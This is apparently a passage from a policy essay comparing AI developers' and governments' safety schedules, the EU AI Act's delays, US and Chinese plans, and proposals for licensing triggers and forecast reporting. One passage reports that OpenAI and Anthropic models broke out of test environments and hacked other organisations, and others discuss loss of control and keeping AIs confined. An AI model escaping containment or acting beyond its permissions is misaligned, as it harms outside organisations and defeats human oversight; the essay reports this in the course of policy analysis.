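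Anthropic could avoid the gap by making the goal due on 1 July 2027 or before any model crosses the threshold, whichever comes first. This would bring back the binding promise it gave up in February, so it would probably object. A weaker version would only require Anthropic to publish, when a model crosses the threshold, how many of the listed improvements are unfinished and when it expects to complete them. That would take little effort and give attackers little help.

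thezvi has a broader objection, that everything Anthropic plans for this threshold would be too little even if it were all complete. Good security could stop thieves and perhaps some misuse by insiders, but it would not prevent a dangerous concentration of power or a loss of control over AI. Anthropic's policy partly concedes this, since it says the company cannot guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

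### Other developers

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced dates for two internal capability goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said the company might totally fail to meet these goals, but he thought the public should know about them. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met the first goal.

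OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a dated safety goal to go with either of these. Its last major one was the Superalignment team's target of July 2027, which it abandoned in 2024. It now relies mainly on conditions, such as safety reviews before wider use. Its defenders can say that conditions are better than dates because the model is held back until the safeguard is ready.

If an automated researcher arrives in March 2028 and needs a protection that takes two years to build, work on the protection should have begun by March 2026. OpenAI may have an internal schedule for such work. Without a public one, outsiders know when the company hopes to have the researcher but can't tell whether the protection will be ready by then.

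Anthropic does the reverse, setting dates for safety work but giving only a loose forecast for capabilities. People need both dates to work out how much slack a developer has. Publicity is also less necessary for meeting a capability goal, because investors, customers and researchers already want the company to meet it.

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the large Chinese developers do not appear to have published anything comparable to Anthropic's roadmap, though a dated promise is easy to miss in a long policy. In March 2026, Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would adopt roadmaps, which seems not to have happened so far, and worried that these companies would instead use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

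Most of these companies' dated safety goals have been about documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the days before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft. The timing suggests that a shared public deadline can get companies to finish a document. xAI then promised a revised version within three months but took more than six to publish it.

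| Developer | Dated capability goals | Dated safety goals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found, only a forecast | Twelve in its roadmap | Six judged met, one retired, five open |
| OpenAI | Research intern by September 2026, automated researcher by March 2028 | Superintelligence alignment by July 2027 | Abandoned in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | None found | Put its first safety framework into practice by early 2025 | Revised framework published in February 2025 |
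| Meta, Microsoft | None found | Publish a framework by February 2025 | Met |
| xAI | None found | Publish a framework by February 2025, revise it within three months | Draft on time, revision over three months late |
| Zhipu (China) | None found | Publish a framework by February 2025 | Not among the twelve companies METR counted in 2025 |

No other Chinese developer was on METR's list either. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published a risk framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities but no schedule for building protections.

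Encryption is an exception to this pattern because standards bodies had already published the methods. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to switch to post-quantum standards in 2027, and Microsoft said in 2025 that it would complete its switch by 2033.

Companies may also have legal reasons to avoid dates. Under California's law, a dated goal in a published safety framework could become an obligation. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, as Williams and Freund point out, which may make it easier to publish ambitious goals elsewhere. Other developers could do the same and leave out details that would help attackers. They would still have to accept that outsiders could see when they were late.

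## How national plans differ from developers' schedules

A developer writes a safety schedule mostly for its own staff. A government usually relies on others to carry out its plan, such as companies, standards committees and local authorities, and many of them have their own reasons for delay. A newly elected government may also change or drop the plan. But unlike a company, a government can bind every developer in its territory.

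### The EU's phased law

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, began in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, followed that August. The largest set of rules covers "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants. These rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

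The high-risk rules require qualities such as accuracy and human oversight, and leave the technical details to standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law, so the later steps depend on the standards. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce them by April 2025. That would have given companies about 15 months to apply them.

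The bodies missed that deadline. The Commission moved it to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the standards committee. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new deadline as August 2025. By the committee's dates, the standards were due in the same month as the rules, which left companies no time to prepare. The committee blamed the delay on technical difficulty, the need for consensus among participants from more than 20 countries, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard.

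In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The first, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the European Parliament briefing lists the rest as still in development.

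Governments were late as well. Several countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group quoted in the IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* (2026), argued that companies deserved the same extra time that policymakers had given themselves.

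Lawmakers then postponed the rules through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Companies that gambled on a delay avoided spending money earlier than they needed to, unlike those that prepared on time, which creates a bad incentive for the next deadline.

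In November 2025, the Commission had proposed a countdown of six or twelve months that would begin once it confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready, instead of a fixed date, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026). Members of the European Parliament preferred fixed dates for predictability and adopted their position by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

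Each side had a good argument. If the obligations had depended on the standards being ready, companies would never have had to comply before they had them. But companies also help write the standards, so every month of delay could have postponed their own obligations. The Commission's proposal limited this problem by setting final dates, and lawmakers later adopted those as the fixed dates. Fixed dates remove the incentive to draft slowly, as long as companies believe the dates will hold.

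The new schedule has the same weakness as the old one. If the remaining standards arrive at the end of 2026, companies will have about 11 months to apply them, less than the original plan allowed. The amending law also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards bodies miss a deadline, but it had not produced any in time, and the amending law lists their absence among the reasons for the postponement. A 2025 checkpoint requiring the Commission to start writing specifications or explain why it had not might have prevented part of the delay.

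### Powers over general-purpose models

The postponement did not affect the rules for the most capable models. Their developers had a year to comply before the Commission could penalise them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and order safeguards. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In serious cases, it can ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

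These rules needed technical details as much as the high-risk ones did, but the Commission had not requested standards for them by October 2026. Developers instead used the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drafted in under a year. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, though Meta refused. Signing does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance. But the code was ready when the rules started, so lawmakers had no reason to move the date.

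The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with developers its first tool of choice and keeps formal powers for cases where this is not enough. In one such case, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, after both companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027.

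Some lawyers think the Act does not cover models that are still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during tests but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer could run dangerous research internally for months before the law applied. OpenAI's model reviews and Anthropic's Risk Reports are meant to start before that point.

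### US tasks with deadlines in days

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, assigned AI tasks to federal agencies. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* lists 150 distinct requirements. Many had deadlines of 90, 180, 270 or 365 days.

The White House said agencies had finished all the 90-day tasks, as MeriTalk reported. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) quotes a White House statement that agencies had completed every task for the first year, more than a hundred, on schedule.

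When the White House declared the 180-day tasks complete, researchers at Stanford found public evidence of completion for only 49 of the 69 requirements, or 71%. Stanford HAI's *Tracking US AI Executive Order* lists another 11 as in progress and nine as lacking conclusive evidence. If the researchers were right about the 11, agencies had completed at most 58 tasks, or 84%. But the researchers could see only what agencies published, and few published clear updates. A government that wants credit for meeting its deadlines could link each completed task to the document that proves it.

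Even the lower figure is good by the standards of public planning. Most of the tasks called for reports, guidance or appointments, and one president had authority over the agencies responsible for them. Some deadlines also depended on earlier work. For example, the White House budget office had 150 days to issue guidance on how agencies should use AI, and each agency then had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. If the guidance had been three months late, the appointments could have been three months late without the agencies missing their 60-day deadline. Relative dates keep a plan realistic, but a planner should also set a fixed date for the last step so that the total delay is visible.

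President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it. Tasks that agencies had turned into working institutions survived better than unfinished rules. The new administration kept the chief AI officers, for instance. But in September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a rule that would have given the government an early view of developers' plans, by requiring them to report every quarter on large training runs, including those planned within the next six months. The department had not completed the rule when Biden left office, and it lapsed.

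Short deadlines also need enforcement. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. By 24 April 2026, agencies had not completed or publicly announced three tasks due on 11 March, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). One was guidance from the Federal Trade Commission on how consumer protection law applies to AI models. The president can dismiss many of the officials responsible for such delays, but outsiders can do little if the White House doesn't press those officials to act.

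### China's staged plans

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in 2017, with stages for 2020, 2025 and 2030. In August 2025 it added an "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. Both plans discuss safety but treat it very differently from growth.

| Year | Growth and adoption | Safety and law |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with leading countries; core AI industry worth over 150 billion yuan | First ethical norms and rules in some areas |
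| 2025 | Major breakthroughs; core industry over 400 billion yuan | An initial system of laws and norms; an ability to assess and control AI security |
| 2027 (AI Plus) | New smart devices and AI agents in use at a rate above 70% | No dated goal |
| 2030 | A leading world centre of AI innovation; core industry over 1 trillion yuan; AI Plus rate above 90% | A more complete system of laws and norms |
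| 2035 (AI Plus) | An "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" | No dated goal |

Officials can measure most of the growth milestones. China's core AI industry had passed 700 billion yuan by 2024, well above the figure planned for 2025. The safety milestones use words such as "initial" and "more complete", which are very easy to satisfy. By 2023 China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, so it can fairly claim to have an initial system. It still had no general AI law at the end of 2025, and a critic could call that a missed milestone.

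Neither plan requires safety measures to be in place before adoption proceeds. The AI Plus plan calls for risk monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, but ministries could reach 90% adoption in 2030 without having any of them ready. One defence of this approach is that China puts its controls in separate regulations. For many generative AI services, companies must pass a security assessment and register the service before offering it to the public. This is a stricter condition than a milestone in a development plan, but it mainly applies to services for the public, so a developer using a model for its own research may not have to meet it.

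### The UK's bill and the Manchester Compact

The UK government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful AI models. It set no date and had not introduced a bill by December 2026. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Andy Burnham would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

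Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In September, a parliamentary committee had called for a bill. One reason for the government's order is that a British law could restrict what American and Chinese companies sell in Britain but not how they train models at home. The government may also want to avoid writing rules that conflict with a later agreement.

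The domestic step now depends on an international one that other governments can block. The G20 works by consensus, and its members include the US, China and Russia. Summits have failed to get everyone's agreement before, as when the US and the UK declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. If the compact fails in the autumn of 2027, the UK will have spent another year without a law. Ministers could reduce this risk by drafting the bill during the negotiations and announcing a date for introducing it, with or without a compact.

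### Two proposals for longer plans

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* details, year by year, its Plan A, a proposed deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, summarises the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the plan, the US and China reach an agreement in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each side can inspect. In the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they stop at about the level of the best human minds, keep these AIs confined, and use them to work on alignment.

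The shared limit depends on inspection, because neither country would hold back if it thought the other was cheating. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. If engineers started on it only after governments signed the deal in 2029, it might not be ready until 2031, a year after companies in the scenario would have fully automated AI research without the deal. The work therefore has to start by about 2028, before any government has agreed to use the technology. Private donors can pay for some of this work, and Alexander has recommended grants to organisations doing it.

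The search for existing chips doesn't have to be perfect. The project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of them, and that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A less thorough search would shorten that period. The deal also has to last long enough for the research. Alexander points out that the New START arms treaty expired in 2026 and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If this deal collapsed, the race would resume with the stockpile of computing power that Forethought warns about.

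The scenario assumes that American leaders make only good decisions, while other governments behave realistically. This makes it useful for finding out which steps have to come first, but it provides much less evidence about whether a real president would take them.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) is organised by three aims instead of by years: access to frontier AI, economic strength and safety. A group of experts wrote it between May and September 2026, in a personal capacity and without company or government funding. They consider guaranteed access crucial for Europe, and concentrate on getting it from foreign developers because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive.

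That choice makes financial sense, but it leaves the rest of the strategy vulnerable to decisions in Washington or San Francisco. If a foreign government or company cut off access, Europe would have to build its own frontier models, and data centres and research teams take years to assemble. That fallback would come too late if governments started on it only after losing access. European leaders could set a deadline for securing binding access agreements, and begin the slowest parts of a domestic project if they miss it.

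### Public and company plans compared

| | Public plans | Company plans |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 90 to 365 days for most tasks in the US order, four years for the AI Act, 13 for China's 2017 plan | Weeks to 17 months for Anthropic's goals, about four years for OpenAI's superintelligence goal |
| Who does the work | Mostly other organisations | Mostly the company's own staff |
| What the planner knows | Reports from companies and tests of some models | Unreleased models, budgets and staffing |
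| How a date changes | A vote, or a new order from the president | A decision by managers |
| What a miss costs | Fines for companies, but rarely anything for officials | Usually embarrassment |
| Main outside pressures | Elections, lobbying and other countries | Competitors and investors |

The largest practical difference is who does the work. When Anthropic fell behind on security, it could reassign 150 engineers within weeks. The European Commission couldn't do this with the standards committee, whose members come from businesses, universities and campaign groups in many countries. A public plan therefore needs a fallback for each step that somebody else controls.

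Companies also know more than governments do. A developer can test a model months before outsiders learn that it exists, and its managers know whether a security team is short of staff. Some governments test models before release, but developers decide how much those governments see. The UK's official risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as Mengesha, Collins and colleagues note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). It would exclude a danger that experts expected in three years, even if the government needed three years to prepare for it.

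Dates in public plans are harder to change than dates in developers' schedules. The EU needed about eight months to get from the Commission's proposal to the amended law, and critics could object at every stage. Anthropic moved a deadline for its secure research environment with ten days left. A slow procedure makes it harder to weaken a plan quietly, but also harder to bring a date forward when AI improves faster than expected. None of the public AI plans described here has brought a date forward for that reason.

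Penalties in public plans mostly fall on companies. The standards bodies, several national governments and the Commission all missed deadlines under the AI Act, apparently without penalty, while a developer that breaks the rules on general-purpose models could be fined 3% of its turnover. People who might be harmed by a faulty high-risk system have to wait up to 16 months longer for protection. Legislators could give officials a reason to meet deadlines by making them publicly explain each missed one within a month, much as the UK government must respond to its climate advisers every year.

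Elections can quickly end a public plan, and a law usually survives them better than an executive order. The AI Act outlasted the European elections of 2024, although lawmakers later weakened its schedule. Officials in Brussels may also worry about trade threats, much as a developer's chief executive worries about a competitor's next model. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with the US.

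### When the licensing body comes too late

Suppose a government announces in January 2027 that a new body will license powerful AI from January 2029. Officials need six months to draft the law, legislators need nine to pass it, and the body needs nine more to hire staff and write its procedures. The country's leading developer expects to automate most of its research in 2027, with a 50% chance of doing so by the end of that year and a 75% chance by the end of 2028.

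If the developer is right about the odds, there is a three-in-four chance that it will automate its research before the licensing body opens. Officials could open the body in April 2028 by hiring staff while legislators debate, but the chance of being too late would still be more than half. If the developer automated its research in July 2027, it would have 18 months without a licence under the original schedule. At the recent pace, AI capability would grow about 35-fold in that time.

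If companies need the licence only to sell a model, a developer could use an automated researcher internally without applying. To prevent this, the government would have to license internal use as well, or at least require notice of it.

A government in this position needs something that works in 2027, even if it is crude.

| By | Interim step | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | An existing AI institute gets staff, secure offices and regular briefings from developers | Ministers rely on published reports, which may be months old |
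| June 2027 | A short law requires notice before internal use of an automated researcher and lets a minister order a pause of up to 60 days | The government has to ask developers to wait voluntarily |
| January 2028 | The institute's staff begin trial reviews under draft licensing rules | The new body opens without experienced reviewers |
| January 2029 | The licensing body opens | Legislators extend the short law |

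A two-month pause would give officials time to examine the evidence, and legislators time to act if the danger were serious, but it would not make an unsafe model safe. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments should settle who will act, and with what authority and resources, well before a developer crosses a threshold. In their pilot study, they judged that governments could rarely use the necessary powers in time without specific preparation. In some scenarios where people lost control of an AI, 12 of the 13 powers they examined had no substitute. These results are tentative, because the team had rated only 13 of 65 powers, each at most twice, but they suggest that a licensing body would not be enough by itself.

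A minister could abuse emergency powers by pausing one company to help a rival, or by repeatedly renewing the order. Legislators could limit this by allowing only one pause per model, requiring the minister to publish reasons and giving the company a quick appeal. Developers might also move their computing abroad, although a large data centre is hard to relocate in a few months. Many governments have no leading developer in their territory. They can control what companies sell to their citizens, but to control what happens in a foreign laboratory they need an agreement such as the one Burnham is seeking.

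If the developer is wrong and automated research arrives in 2031, the government will have paid for a small team and passed a law earlier than it needed to. That is a modest loss compared with having no one ready if it arrives in 2027.

### Giving governments the forecasts

In the licensing example, officials could have spotted the problem a year earlier if they had known what the developer expected. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice already commit to providing something similar. They define risk levels and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. They can give a range or a set of probabilities, and must explain their assumptions. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy.

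A government gains most by collecting forecasts from every major developer, because the danger begins when the first of them automates research. Suppose three companies privately put their chances of doing so next year at 10%, 20% and 40%. If their progress were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 57%. Their progress is probably linked, since they use similar methods and chips, so the real figure is likely between 40% and 57%. A company that knew only its own forecast could not calculate this range.

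Developers may not give honest forecasts. A company looking for investors has a reason to sound optimistic, while one hoping to avoid regulation may play down its progress. Officials can compare what a company tells them with what it tells its shareholders, and check how accurate its past forecasts were. An unpublished forecast from a listed company could move its share price, so officials who see it would need rules against leaks and insider trading.

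A more serious objection is that governments might use the forecasts to race. A defence ministry that learned that automated research was a year away might spend heavily on it, or try to take control of the developer. Giving the information to a civilian regulator would reduce this risk but not remove it, since other departments could demand access. Even so, officials who know nothing until a developer announces success would have to make the same decisions in less time.

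### Reporting duties in law

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries cover part of the period that the AI Act may miss. If a developer makes a material change to its published safety framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

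The EU's code goes further into how a company organises its safety work. Signatories must decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each systemic risk, and give these people appropriate resources, including computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses these duties and offers a checklist for dividing responsibilities. The requirement on resources might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team get its chips. But the code doesn't quantify "appropriate", so the AI Office would need to see what resources each company planned to provide for the quarter and what it delivered.

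California can impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation, whereas an EU fine for a company with €40 billion in annual turnover could reach €1.2 billion. Fines of any size matter only if officials can detect violations, and a company may not report its own. California's law therefore also protects employees who report certain dangers.

Critics say reporting duties produce paperwork, and that a company can describe a danger accurately without reducing it. They also worry that developers will write vaguer plans once departing from a plan can bring a fine. These are good reasons to ask for a few specific facts instead of a longer narrative: which safeguards the company will need next, when each will be ready, and when it expects a model that requires them. An official can then calculate how much time the company has to spare. To avoid discouraging ambitious goals, the law could punish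 a company for a false or missing report, but not for a late safeguard that it reports honestly.

State laws are also vulnerable because Congress could override them, and Trump's executive order of December 2025 was part of a push for this. If Congress did so, a developer that had built its reporting around California's rules could probably keep reporting voluntarily, but its competitors might stop.

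### Public duties that start at a trigger

Governments could also apply capability triggers to themselves. The AI Act already has a simple version, based on computing power. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 training operations, and the model then normally counts as posing systemic risk. This meant lawmakers did not have to guess the year in which somebody would build such a model, but the threshold, like any based on compute, becomes outdated as algorithms improve.

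A trigger based on ability would stay relevant for longer, but people would argue about it. METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, was too uncertain to show whether progress had doubled. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block action altogether. Legislators could name three independent evaluators in advance and act when two agree that the threshold has been crossed. They would also have to guarantee the evaluators access to internal models, or a developer could delay the trigger by withholding evidence.

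Another objection, on democratic grounds, is that legislators would be approving strong powers for a situation they could not yet see, and technical experts would decide when those powers began. A sunset clause would partly answer this by ending the powers after a year unless the legislature renewed them.

The European Parliament's objection to conditional dates would apply too, because companies could not know when their obligations would start. Setting a latest start date would give them some certainty. For example, legislators could have licensing begin on 1 January 2029, or 90 days after two of the three evaluators find that AI leads half of a developer's research, whichever comes first. Ninety days would be enough for a licensing body to start work if it already had staff, offices and tested procedures. If officials still had to create the body, which takes about a year, the trigger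 would have to allow much more time.
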